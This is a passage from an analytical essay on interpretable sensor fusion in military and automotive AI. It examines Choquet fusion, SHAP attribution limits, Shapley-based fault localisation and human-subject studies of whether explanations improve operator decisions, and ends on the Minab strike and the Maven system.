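Training sets the numbers $w_m$ and $\lambda$. Suppose the map gives the camera a reliability of 0.4 and LiDAR 0.8, and $\lambda$ is 1. If the feature terms are equal, the weights are 1/3 and 2/3, in proportion to the reliabilities. If the camera's feature term is higher by 1, its weight rises to 0.58, and the network relies more on the camera than on LiDAR in an area where the map rates LiDAR as more reliable.

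The map raised mAP by 1.3 points in TransFusion, 1.1 in BEVFusion and 0.4 in FUTR3D. Extra training accounted for 0.3 of BEVFusion's gain, and a random map lowered its score by 0.2, so most of that gain came from the information in the map. GAFusion's gain of 0.1 was not statistically significant, and Cao and colleagues suggest it was small because GAFusion had already learned when to rely on each sensor.

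Most of each host network is still unreadable, including the encoders that produce the features, the learned feature term in the new layer, and the layers that merge the weighted features and detect objects. The map describes two other detectors, not the host's own use of its sensors. It omits the object's class, which is unavailable before detection, even though class was one of the strongest influences on which sensor worked. It also has no direct information about light or weather, so an area's camera reliability could stay high at night. It counts missed objects but not false detections.

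### Does readability cost accuracy?

In their 2022 presentation, Raz and colleagues state as a general fact that AI models trade performance against interpretability. The results so far support this only in part:

| Readable method | Result | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choquet fusion of seven classifiers (Islam and colleagues) | 97.41% accuracy | Best single classifier | 96.50% |
| Choquet fusion with evidence against (Vakharia and Du) | 0.711 AUC | Nearest neighbours | 0.795 |
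| Traffic reasoner (Harborne and colleagues) | 0.79 precision | Neural network | 0.98 |
| Regression tree (Harborne and colleagues) | 89% accuracy | Neural network | Slightly better |
| Late fusion using the reliability map (Cao and colleagues) | 66.7 mAP | BEVFusion | 68.5 |
| BEVFusion with the reliability map (Cao and colleagues) | 69.6 mAP | BEVFusion with the same extra training | 68.8 |

The Choquet result for aerial photographs shows that readable fusion can improve on its inputs. It doesn't show that readable fusion performs as well as unreadable fusion, because it wasn't compared with an unreadable network that fuses the same seven classifiers. This is a guess, but such a network might have had little to add, since the learned table was almost a plain average.

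Every readable method scored lower than the neural network it replaced. The losses ranged from slight to nearly 20 points of precision, and the largest came from a rule its designers had deliberately kept simple. The late-fusion result, 1.8 points below BEVFusion, is the most relevant to sensor fusion.

Part of that loss may come from merging the data late rather than from making the fusion readable, since late fusion combines only finished detections. The reliability map improved BEVFusion when added at the feature level, but it made only one of the influences on the weights readable. None of these experiments tested a feature-level combining step that a person could read in full, so they don't show how much accuracy such a step would lose.

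They also can't settle the question for threat assessment, which none of them tested. The case for readable models is stronger there, because a neural network has few real attacks to learn from. The hand-built threat classifier that reached up to 95% in simulation used expert probabilities much as a Bayesian network does. Losing a little average accuracy might also be worth it if that lets officers find a mistake like the one in the traffic formula before an attack.

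### Unreadable inputs

A readable fusion rule can still take inputs that engineers cannot trace. If a neural network produces the radar's confidence of 0.9, the Choquet calculation shows how the system used that value but not how the network arrived at it. Critics can fairly object that a readable rule moves the problem to an earlier stage instead of solving it.

A sound rule can still give a wrong result if its inputs are wrong. Suppose the radar's network is overconfident and outputs 0.9 when it should output 0.5. With the correct input, the worths in the air-defence table give a result of 0.47 instead of 0.66, so the alarm should not have sounded. An engineer who studied only the table would find nothing wrong. In the aerial-photograph experiment, overconfident classifiers even spoiled the learning of the table itself.

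Braines and colleagues give an example of how a person can make this worse while trying to help. They connected a general activity-recognition network to a nightclub camera, and it frequently reported shot put and hammer throwing. A user can mark these labels as normal for that camera, so that later services ignore them. The rule is readable, but if someone in the club started swinging a heavy object, the network might well label it as hammer throwing, and the system would discard the report.

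Advocates reply that the upstream problem is smaller than the original one. If a network only has to decide whether an image contains a jet, people can check its output by looking at the image, and testers can measure how often it is right when it gives a score of 0.9. They cannot check a single large network's threat score this way when officers disagree about the threat. If a modular system raises a false alarm, the engineer can also see whether the camera's network misidentified the aircraft or the rule gave the camera's evidence too much weight, and repair only the faulty part.

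Designers can also make the inputs more meaningful. *CHOQOLATE* applies Choquet layers to concepts instead of raw features, and trains them to make the prediction directly rather than to imitate another network. In air defence, the concepts might be "swept wings" or "descending". A network would still have to recognise the swept wings, but an operator could check for them with binoculars.

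## Whether the credits given to sensors are correct

An operator can check for swept wings with binoculars, but nothing in the sky corresponds to a radar credit of 0.43. The number is correct in a narrow sense, since anyone who averages the radar's effect over all six orders will get it again. Engineers usually want to know something else, which is whether the radar drove the alarm. That could mean several things, and an engineer can check each of them:

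- **Removal.** The credit predicts how far the score falls without the sensor.
- **Small changes.** A positive credit means that a slightly higher reading would raise the score, and a credit of zero means that the reading makes no difference.
- **Known faults.** If one sensor is faulty, the credits point to that sensor.
- **Separation.** A sensor's credit stays the same when only another sensor's data change.

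The credits for the air-defence alarm fail the removal check. Any other division would fail it too, because the three removal effects add up to 1.40 and the credits must add up to 0.80.

### Does SHAP give a formula for the network?

The analytical expression that Raz and colleagues expect from SHAP holds for only one aircraft, although the word "expression" suggests a formula that would also work for other aircraft.

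The small network that sounds the alarm for fast aircraft with no identification signal shows the difference. Its score is 0.88 for a fast, silent aircraft and 0.12 for any other. With a slow aircraft that identifies itself as the baseline, SHAP splits the rise equally:

$$0.88 = 0.12 + \underbrace{0.38}_{\text{fast}} + \underbrace{0.38}_{\text{silent}}$$

Suppose the next aircraft is also fast but identifies itself. Dropping the second 0.38 gives a score of 0.50, but the network's actual score is 0.12.

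The expression would apply to other aircraft if the network were a weighted sum of its inputs. An input's credit would then be its weight times its distance from the baseline average, so an engineer could divide the credit by that distance to get the weight and use it for every aircraft. But such a network has no interactions between inputs, and anyone could read its weights without SHAP.

The claim can be read more generously. Experts could calculate credits for thousands of aircraft and plot them against the readings, much as Raz and colleagues did with the descending vehicle. In the small network, radio silence would have a credit of 0.38 for fast aircraft and 0 for slow ones. From this difference, the experts could tell that an interaction exists. That is useful, but the plot summarizes past cases and doesn't replace the network's own calculation.

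### One set of credits, many networks

A second air-defence network with no interactions between its sensors could give them the same credits for today's aircraft as the original network does. Its score would start at 0.10, and it would always add 0.43 for radar data like today's, 0.13 for the camera data and 0.23 for the receiver data. Without the receiver, the second network would score 0.67 and still sound the alarm, while the original would score 0.40 and not sound it. Someone who has only the credits can't tell which network is in use.

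*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for small changes to an input. The result covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, when a network is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's credit depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the slope of the output along a straight path from the baseline to the actual input.

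A network with a single input shows the problem. Suppose the threat score depends only on speed. The baseline is 100 metres a second, where the score is 0.10, and the current aircraft flies at 250, where the score is 0.50. Completeness requires the credit for speed to be 0.40. But the score could still be rising at 250 in one network, while in another it could have peaked at 240 and be falling. If the aircraft slowed slightly, the score would fall in the first network and rise in the second. A third network could have a score of 0.10 at both speeds and still change steeply around 250. Speed would then have a credit of zero, although a small change in speed would change the score a lot.

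The proof is similar. For any behavior near the current input, one can adjust the network's output further away, where the baseline lies, until the credit equals any chosen number. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough for this, because ReLU networks can reproduce any piecewise linear function. The baseline only has to include a point outside the immediate neighbourhood of the current input, and a single training example can be enough.

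Bilodeau and colleagues state their result in terms of a test in which a user looks at the credits and decides, for example, whether the score rises or falls with speed. The test has one success rate for networks where the score rises and another for networks where it falls. A user who tosses a coin instead is right 50% of the time on each kind of network. In the worst case, no rule based on the credits can guarantee a better combination of the two rates than guessing.

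People do draw the conclusions that this result rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' survival. In experiments on eight standard datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues found that complete and linear methods could also mislead on average, not only in specially constructed cases.

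A defender of SHAP can reply that the theorem covers every possible network, including very strange ones, and that the network at the air-defence post might be nearly linear around the current aircraft. The sign of a credit would then be a good guide. That may well be true of many networks, but somebody has to establish it for this one by varying the inputs and watching the score, which answers the original question without any credits.

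Another reply is that the Shapley value divides up a total and was never meant to predict the effect of a change. I think this is the better defence, but it means the credits lack much of what users want from them.

When fusion experts check whether silence raises the threat score, as they expect from their knowledge of the field, they are testing a prediction about how the score changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the network repeatedly to answer it. To find out whether speed matters near 250 metres a second, an engineer can run the network at 240, 245, 255 and 260. For whole sensors, this often requires no extra runs. An engineer who calculates exact Shapley values for three sensors already has the scores for all eight combinations of sensors, and could report them next to the credits.

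### Comparisons that could never occur

Part of the trouble comes from the baseline. Cao and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian 45 metres away. To measure how much the number of LiDAR points on the pedestrian matters, ordinary SHAP replaces it with the numbers from other objects in the dataset, including nearby trucks with hundreds of points. No pedestrian at 45 metres could return that many. The credit therefore depends partly on the model's output for impossible objects, and training did not ensure that this output would be sensible.

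Their remedy is to compare each object only with others in the same distance zone. This changes only the background sample, not the Shapley formula. They applied it to the model that predicts which of two single-sensor detectors will find an object, so the credits go to attributes of the object, such as its size, and not to sensors inside a fusion network.

The attribute with the most credit was different in every zone:

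| Distance | Attribute with the most credit | Share of all credit |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | Number of LiDAR points | 0.36 |
| 10 to 30 m | Class of object | 0.23 |
| 30 to 50 m | Size of object | 0.34 |
| Over 50 m | Distance | 0.40 |

Ordinary SHAP, applied to all the objects together, ranked the number of points first, distance second and class third. That order didn't match the ranking in any of the zones. Within 10 metres, for example, distance ranked fourth.

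To check their credits, Cao and colleagues replaced the three highest-ranked attributes with average values for the zone and measured how far the model's prediction moved. It moved 5% to 34% further than when they replaced the top three from a version of SHAP that allows for correlated attributes but uses the whole dataset. They acknowledge that this test isn't neutral, because the replacement values come from the same zones as their baseline. They got better evidence by changing the method itself. The rankings within each zone barely changed when they estimated the credits differently, and the sequence of leading attributes stayed the same when they moved the zone boundaries.

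Zones also change what the credits measure. When Cao and colleagues divided the objects by direction as well as distance, the share of credit for direction fell from 0.07–0.12 to 0.03–0.07. Direction affected the detectors as much as before, but objects in the same sector differ little in direction, so comparing them left out most of its effect. At the air-defence post, comparing a jet 12 km away only with other aircraft at 10 to 15 km would avoid pairing its radar echo with a camera image taken at 1 km, but the credits would then show very little about how much distance mattered.

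### Finding a sensor known to be faulty

Simulated faults give a test with a known right answer. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, examined whether Shapley values can identify a sensor whose readings an attacker has altered. In their work, $v(S)$ measures how unusual the readings from a set of sensors are, and has nothing to do with threats:

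$$v(S) = \ln\frac{1}{f(x_S)}$$

Here $f(x_S)$ is the probability density of those readings in normal operation, so rarer readings get a higher score. They compared two tests. One flags a sensor if its Shapley value is above a threshold, and the other flags it if $v(i)$, the score for that sensor's reading alone, is above a threshold. Each test uses the threshold that gives it the fewest errors.

If the sensors are independent, the two tests are identical, and the proof is short. The joint density of independent readings is the product of their separate densities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

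$$v(S) = \sum_{j \in S} v(j)$$

Adding sensor $i$ to any set therefore raises the score by the same amount:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = v(i)$$

The Shapley value is an average of these differences, which are all equal, so $\phi_i = v(i)$. If the radar, camera and receiver have separate scores of 2, 1 and 5, the receiver adds 5 in every order and its Shapley value is 5. The Shapley test makes the same decisions as the simple one, but with ten sensors it needs scores for 1,024 sets instead of ten. In simulations with 20 million runs, the two tests had the same error rates in every setting.

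Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, proved the same thing for a score that compares how probable the readings are with and without a fault.

The result doesn't apply to a threat score. Even when sensors are independent, a network can combine their data in an interaction, as the small network does with speed and radio silence. Blum and colleagues extend their proof to any score that is a sum of separate scores, but engineers choose neural fusion largely because its scores are not sums of this kind. Sensors that observe the same aircraft are also rarely independent.

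### When the sensors are correlated

Blum and colleagues also simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and put a fault only in the second. As the fault grew, the probability that the Shapley test flagged the healthy first sensor rose towards 1. The simple test's false alarm rate for the first sensor stayed the same, because it does not use the second sensor's reading.

The formula for two sensors shows why:

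$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,v(1) + \tfrac12\,\bigl[v(1,2) - v(2)\bigr]$$

The first half measures how unusual the first reading is on its own, and the second half measures how unusual it is given the second reading. Suppose both readings normally vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The first sensor is healthy and reads 0, while the second is faulty and reads 5. If the readings have a correlation of 0.8, a reading of 5 from the second sensor predicts a reading of 4 from the first, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The actual reading is almost seven of these smaller standard deviations below the prediction, so the healthy sensor looks very suspicious.

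The faulty sensor still has the higher Shapley value in this example, at about 24 compared with 12. With two sensors, $\phi_1 - \phi_2$ always equals $v(1) - v(2)$, so Shapley values and separate scores rank the sensors in the same order. An engineer who wants to know which of the two is more suspicious can use either. The mistake comes from comparing each sensor's Shapley value with a fixed threshold.

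Fang and Blum studied a different case, in which only the first sensor can be faulty and the fault adds a known amount to its reading. They claim that when the correlation is strong, the Shapley test is better than the simple test if the correlation is positive and worse if it is negative. These are the error rates for a fault of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The last column is a recalculation from their formula for the Shapley value:

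| Test | Published, correlation 0.8 | Published, correlation −0.8 | Recalculated, either sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sensor alone | 22.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Shapley value | 3.1% | 31.4% | 11.9% |
| Best possible test | not given | not given | 10.6% |

The claim about negative correlation appears to be wrong. Reversing the sign of every reading from the second sensor changes a correlation of −0.8 to 0.8 without adding or removing any information, so the error rate must be the same for both correlations. The proof treats one coefficient as positive, but its own formula makes that coefficient negative when the correlation is negative. The published error rate of 3.1% can't be right either, because even an ideal test would be wrong 10.6% of the time. That figure is for a fault of 3, after using the second sensor to predict part of the first sensor's noise, which reduces the standard deviation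 from 2 to 1.2.

With the corrected figures, the Shapley test is better than the simple test for either sign, and nearly as good as the best test. This is compatible with the false alarms in the earlier simulation. A disagreement between the two sensors is evidence against the first if engineers know that the second is healthy, but if either could be faulty, it doesn't show which one is. The Shapley formula doesn't account for which sensors are trustworthy, so engineers have to supply that knowledge.

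### Swapping one sensor's data

Park and colleagues also tried their data-swapping test on SHAP and on a combined method. The combined method first splits the output by sensor with their layer-wise decomposition, then uses SHAP to divide the remainder. The figures are correlations between the unchanged sensor's share before and after the swap:

| Sensors in the network | Data replaced | Share measured | SHAP | Combined method |
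|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and camera | Radar | Camera | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Radar and camera | Camera | Radar | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| LiDAR and camera | LiDAR | Camera | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| LiDAR and camera | Camera | LiDAR | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| All three | Radar and LiDAR | Camera | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| All three | Camera and LiDAR | Radar | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| All three | Camera and radar | LiDAR | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The combined method is more stable in every row, but that makes it more correct only if the camera's share should stay the same when only the radar data change. The swap test assumes this, which is often false in a network whose inputs interact. In the small air-defence network, radio silence has a credit of 0.38 when the aircraft is fast. If the engineer swaps in radar data from a slow aircraft, silence no longer affects the score, so its credit should fall to 0. A method that still gave silence 0.38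 would get a perfect result on the swap test even though that credit was wrong.

SHAP's lower correlations could therefore come from errors, real interactions between the sensors, or both. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody knows the correct shares.

The decomposition also has a built-in advantage because it keeps the original scene's on-off settings after the swap. For example, the ReLU unit with 0.6 from the radar, 0.6 from the camera and a bias of −1 switches off if the new radar data supply only 0.3. With the old settings, the camera's part is still 0.6 and the parts, including the bias, add up to −0.1, which the real unit could never output. The decomposition's perfect stability is therefore a property of the network with its settings frozen, and the real network may respond to the new scene quite differently. The combined method shares much of this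 stability because SHAP divides only the remainder.

A fairer test would use a network whose interactions the engineers already know, perhaps because they wrote its rule by hand. They could then check whether each credit changes when it should and otherwise stays the same.

### Are the credits more useful than random ones?

Credits that contain real information about a network should be more useful than random numbers. Rastogi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-TS*, provide an indirect test with wearable motion sensors. They used SHAP and Integrated Gradients to find the sensor channels and moments that mattered most to a network that recognises activities such as walking. A large language model turned these into written explanations, and a smaller model learned from the explanations to name the activity and justify its answer. They then repeated the training with other credits:

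| Credits used in training | Average accuracy over seven datasets |
|---|---|
| SHAP and Integrated Gradients combined | 84.4% |
| SHAP alone | 82.6% |
| Random credits | 82.2% |
| Integrated Gradients alone | 81.6% |
| No credits | 80.7% |
| Only the 10% of channels with the least credit | 79.9% |

The combined credits beat random ones by 2.2 percentage points in accuracy, and the least-credited channels did worst, so the credits seem to contain some information. But SHAP alone was only 0.4 points better than random credits, and Integrated Gradients alone was slightly worse. Accuracy is also a loose measure of whether credits are correct, because a language model comes between the credits and the final result.

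The same experiments show how easily a wrong credit can go unnoticed in a written explanation. Rastogi and colleagues altered the reference explanations they use to grade the model's output. In one version they only reworded the text, and in another they replaced the sensors it cited with plausible but wrong ones. BERTScore, a common measure of text similarity, fell from 95.6 to 95.1 for the rewording and to 95.2 for the wrong sensors. On a stricter measure, in which language models compare the explanations step by step, agreement on the overall conclusion fell by less than one point for the rewording and by 72 points for the wrong sensors.

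## Whether explanations help the people who use the system

When Rastogi and colleagues put the wrong sensors into an explanation, the text-similarity score barely fell. A person might notice the mistake more easily, but an operator with half a minute for each aircraft might not. Even a correct explanation is useful to operators only if they make better decisions with it than without it, and researchers can find that out only by testing people.

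### What an explanation could add

Suppose a share $q$ of the alarms at the air-defence post are right. The operator accepts a share $a$ of the right alarms and a share $b$ of the wrong ones. The share of correct decisions is then

$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a + (1-q)(1-b)$$

If 90% of alarms are right, an operator who accepts all of them is correct 90% of the time. An operator who rejects half of the wrong alarms, but also a tenth of the right ones, is correct only 86% of the time. The second operator's mistakes are also more serious, because missing an attack is usually worse than responding to a false alarm. An explanation therefore has to help operators tell right alarms from wrong ones, not just make them more suspicious or more trusting in general.

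Advocates think explanations can help users by exposing errors. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from the sensor maker HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, gives an example with a submarine. A network can't clearly classify a vessel seen through the periscope as civilian or military. Its top two labels are training ship (28%) and patrol boat (20%). A heat map for the military label highlights the front of the boat. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon, and orders a dive to avoid colliding with what is actually a fishing boat.

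The heat maps are real, but the researchers picked the photograph to illustrate the idea, and the officer is fictional. A real officer in a hurry might mistake the harpoon for a gun, and the heat map would then make the wrong label more convincing.

Explanations could also teach operators when to rely on a system. After fifty alarms, a crew might notice that those based mainly on camera data are often wrong at dusk. An operator who has to justify a decision afterward also needs a better reason than a score of 0.71.

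Wolfgang Koch (2024), chief scientist at the German defence research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, sets a more demanding standard in an opinion piece for the International Society of Information Fusion's magazine. He wants designers to guarantee that human decision makers keep "full superiority of information, decision-making, and execution of action".

Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with sensor fusion, which armed forces use because nobody can take in all the data. But Koch doesn't ask for a full account of the network's calculations, and calls full explainability "an unfulfillable promise". At best, explanation methods turn a black box into a grey one. Koch emphasises a reliable picture of the situation that includes its own gaps. At the air-defence post, a notice that fog has covered the camera and the last radar echo is eight seconds old would partly provide this, and it wouldn't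 require Shapley values.

Koch also accepts that some combat decisions have to be automatic. People would then take responsibility in advance for the design and use of the system, and an operator could still overrule it.

### What an explanation could cost

At 240 words a minute, reading a 60-word explanation takes 15 seconds, half the time the operator has. A second aircraft approaching at 250 metres a second covers 3.75 km in those 15 seconds, and the operator may not notice it while reading about the first.

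The system may also need time to write the explanation. The offline assistant for Brazilian air-force analysts took almost three times as long when it had to justify its answers. Faster hardware would help, since Dantas and colleagues ran it on a laptop with too little graphics memory for the main model. The main model scored the same when it had to justify its answers, but a smaller model got 5 out of 10 right instead of 7. The randomness settings also differed between the two runs, so the justifications may not have caused the whole drop.

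The more serious worry is unearned trust, since an explanation can divide credit clearly even when the output is wrong. If a clear explanation makes people more confident whether or not the output is right, $a$ and $b$ both rise, and the operator catches fewer errors.

Some critics think explanations are the wrong priority for soldiers, and that crews would benefit more from practising with a fusion system, including when it fails. They compare the crew to a dog handler, who can't inspect the dog's reasoning but, after months of training together, can predict what it will do. Crews can use both practice and explanations, but the two compete for their time.

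### How rarely researchers check

Most research on explainable AI never tests whether explanations help anyone. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory spent three months with a librarian refining searches of Scopus, a large database of research papers. They narrowed the results in stages:

| Stage | Papers | Share of all |
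|---|---|---|
| Mentions explainable AI or a similar term | 18,254 | 100% |
| Also mentions human testing, feedback or interviews | 253 | 1.39% |
| On topic after reading | 237 | 1.30% |
| Tests the method with people | 128 | 0.70% |

Three people scored each of the 253 papers and settled disagreements together. Of the 237 on-topic papers, 109 had no human evaluation. Some of these papers argued that their method was explainable by design and so needed no evaluation.

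The 0.7% figure is probably too low. The search looked for terms about human testing only in titles and abstracts, so it would miss a paper that describes its participants only in the main text. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five papers tested their methods with users. They also point out that the share would still be only 7% if their count were ten times too low.

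Many of the tests that do exist are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 don't state how many people took part. Many used college students instead of the pilots or doctors who would use the system, and some had only two or three experts. Some only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, which doesn't measure whether they made better decisions.

### Fused displays in the cockpit

Some of the most relevant experiments are about thirty years old. In *Explanatory tool for decision support on data-fused panoramic cockpit displays*, Coxell, Shorter and colleagues (1995) simulated a fighter cockpit display that combined data from several sources. They developed the scenarios in discussions with Royal Air Force aircrew.

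The basic display showed the type, speed and direction of each hostile aircraft. Three other versions added an explanation of the threat in text, in graphics or in both. The explanations covered the zones where the enemy's missiles could reach the pilot and how likely those missiles were to succeed. In the first experiment, participants had to pick the most dangerous of three hostile aircraft. In the second, they saw explanations for a single aircraft and judged whether each was correct.

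Participants remembered the hostile aircraft less well with explanations than with only the basic display. They also failed to identify wrong explanations in text, which Coxell and colleagues took as a sign that the text wasn't transparent. The poorer memory may not matter if a pilot can look at the display again, but it would leave the pilot with less information if the display failed.

The experiments also suggest a risk in making operators distrustful. Participants in a low-trust condition made fewer correct decisions and reported lower situational awareness than those in a high-trust condition. Low trust reduced correct decisions most when the explanation was text alone.

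Graphics did well in a more realistic follow-up, *Validation of the Explanatory Concept for Decision Support in Air-to-Air Combat* (Bunting, Selcon and colleagues, 1997). Military pilots fought each other beyond visual range in a simulator. All three versions of their display showed fused data. One also showed the zones in which each side's missiles would succeed, another added only the enemy's zones, and the third added neither.

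Pilots attacked and understood the situation best when they could see both sides' zones, but evaded best when they could see only the enemy's. This is good evidence that an explanatory display can improve performance, because the pilots had live opponents and the researchers measured how well they fought. It also suggests that extra information can get in the way, since a pilot trying to escape has less use for a drawing of where to fire.

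Stedmon and Selcon later tested simpler drawings of these zones, including versions with one axis, two axes and a circle. They measured response times, errors, memory and awareness, and concluded that the simpler drawings might also be useful to pilots.

These displays all explained what the enemy could do, but not how the system had combined its sensor data. A pilot could have understood the missile zones without knowing that the aircraft's position came from a faulty radar.

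### A test with wrong alerts about drones

A study from August 2026 comes closer to the explanations that fusion engineers propose. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested a detector of cyberattacks on drones. The detector fuses network traffic data with flight data, but it uses a large set of decision trees instead of a neural network.

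The 57 participants all had some experience with AI or machine learning. The researchers divided them equally into three groups:

- **No explanation.** Participants saw only the detector's verdict.
- **Dashboard.** Participants could also look up SHAP credits, charts of how each input generally affects the output, and counterfactual examples. They could change inputs themselves to see what the detector would do.
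- **Conversation.** Participants asked questions in ordinary language, and a language model answered using the same methods as the dashboard.

Each participant reviewed the same 20 alerts after the event. The detector was right about 14 and wrong about six. The researchers chose the alerts so that the detector's reported confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

Participants decided once before using the interface and again afterward. This makes it possible to separate warranted from unwarranted reliance, using two measures:

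$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{times the participant switched to the detector's correct verdict}}{\text{times the participant was wrong at first and the detector was right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{times the participant kept a correct judgment}}{\text{times the participant was right at first and the detector was wrong}}$$

RAIR stands for relative positive AI reliance and RSR for relative positive self-reliance. The best value of each is 1. If a participant at first doubts four wrong verdicts but then accepts three of them, the RSR is 0.25.

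| Measure (average) | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the detector | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Correct final decisions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Both interfaces improved accuracy, which supports the case for explanations, but a person could have scored 0.70 by accepting every verdict without reading anything. The conversation group scored almost exactly that, and the dashboard group scored only slightly higher.

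If each final decision was simply to accept or reject the verdict, the accuracy formula can be solved for $a$ and $b$:

| Group | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 76% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 93% | 70% |
| Conversation | 93% | 80% |

By this calculation, the dashboard led people to accept more right verdicts without accepting more wrong ones overall. Its low RSR means that it still led many participants to accept wrong verdicts they had at first doubted, so it must also have led others to reject wrong verdicts they had at first accepted. The conversation raised acceptance of both right and wrong verdicts, which is what critics of explanations fear.

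Participants nevertheless rated the conversation slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 versus 3.90) and trusted the two about equally. A developer who relied on these ratings would probably have chosen the conversation, even though it did more to lead people to abandon correct judgments.

Some of the published statistics look too strong for a study of 57 people. A rough recalculation from the averages and their spread, with one observation per person, still supports the fall in RSR. If the interfaces had no effect, differences at least that large would occur about 0.4% of the time. For RAIR, the recalculated figure is about 50%, compared with the published 0.4%, so the apparent rise in warranted reliance could easily be chance.

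Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make users stop and think before they accept an answer. In one common version, people commit to their own judgment first. The participants in this study had already done that, and most still gave up correct judgments, so a useful forcing step would probably have to make users check the evidence itself.

The participants weren't drone operators, and they reviewed past incidents instead of responding to live ones. Real operators might know enough to resist a wrong verdict, but they would have less time to check it.

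### Trials with working operators

Tests with professionals are small, and they don't always measure decisions. Ternus (2024) put 18 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator with an assistant that monitors conditions along the route and suggests alternative airports. The study varied how much detail the explanations gave to see how this affected trust. The pilots were willing to use the assistant and found it easy to use, but neither result shows that explanations improved their choice of airport. Advising pilots about a flight is also a different task from fusing sensor data into a threat score.

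The Brazilian study involved real military analysts, but it doesn't test explanations on people, because none of the analysts worked with the assistant.

The analysts wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and rated how demanding it was. Mental demand averaged 6.0 out of 7 and overall workload 4.2. These ratings are a baseline for the next trial that Dantas and colleagues plan, in which the same analysts will write reports with the assistant. That trial could show whether answers with citations save effort or add to it.

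Only the cockpit experiments and the drone study therefore used fused data. None of them tested whether an operator makes better decisions after seeing how a neural network combined its sensor inputs.

### Why one explanation doesn't suit everyone

The fighter pilots needed different drawings for attack and evasion, despite having the same training and aircraft. Operators, engineers and testers differ from one another much more than those pilots did. In *Human-AI Teaming*, the National Academies distinguish transparency, which lets a person follow what a system is doing in real time, from explainability, which gives the reasons for an output afterwards. The operator at the air-defence post mostly needs transparency during an alarm, while the engineer who investigates it the next day needs an explanation.

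Official principles for military AI don't specify what explanation an operator should see on screen. NATO's list includes explainability and traceability. The US Department of Defense's version of traceability, as HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB summarise it, calls for technical experts to have an appropriate understanding of the technology.

The white paper's design for protecting a military camp handles this by adding detail in layers. An airborne sensor watches several square kilometres around the camp, and a program looks for unusual movement:

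1. The map shows two events, a fast vehicle to the south and a group of people to the east. A short report lists how much features such as speed and direction contributed to each threat assessment.
2. The officer clicks on the group. The program is sure that they are people but unsure whether they are playing, running or digging, and it reports that it needs more information.
3. The officer turns two cameras towards the events. The group turns out to be children playing, and the vehicle is a truck carrying armed people.
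4. The program recommends asking the local police to escort the children away and taking stronger measures against the truck. The officer decides what to do, and can act earlier or wait.

The third step, in which the officer gets better evidence, is probably the most useful. A SHAP chart showing that speed contributed to the score wouldn't have revealed that the people were children.

The officer also has to click to confirm each important update, and the program records every click, so investigators could later reconstruct what was on the screen and when. But an officer who sees forty such messages in a shift may confirm them without reading them, and the record would then overstate what the officer knew. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB present the interface as a design and report no trial with users, so we don't know how often this would happen.

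### Testing the people and the system together

US law requires operational testing, the stage that the Department of Defense's manual covers, to establish whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users. A network's accuracy on withheld data isn't enough to show this, however good the data are, because the crew's decisions also affect the result.

For the air-defence post, testers could show crews a mixture of right and wrong alarms, with and without explanations, and score the crews' final decisions. They would need enough wrong alarms to measure $b$ as well as $a$. They would also need a great many decisions. Suppose crews are right 70% of the time without explanations and the testers hope for 80% with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, at the usual 5% risk of a false positive, the number of decisions needed in each condition is

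$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.2)}{(0.8 - 0.7)^2} \approx 290$$

At 20 alarms per operator, that requires 15 operators for each condition. The actual number is higher because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Four specialists, like the Brazilian analysts, would each have to judge about 73 alarms in each condition, and the result might reflect those four people more than analysts in general.

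Testers should also include alarms where the verdict is correct but the explanation is wrong. Otherwise they can't tell whether operators read the explanations or just follow the score. The 1995 cockpit study is still one of the few that tested whether people notice wrong explanations.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

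The US military was using Maven, which earlier Pentagon data had shown to be weak in bad weather. By 2026 it did much more than identify objects. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. This makes Maven a fusion system, and the strike might look like an example of the harm an untraceable network can do.

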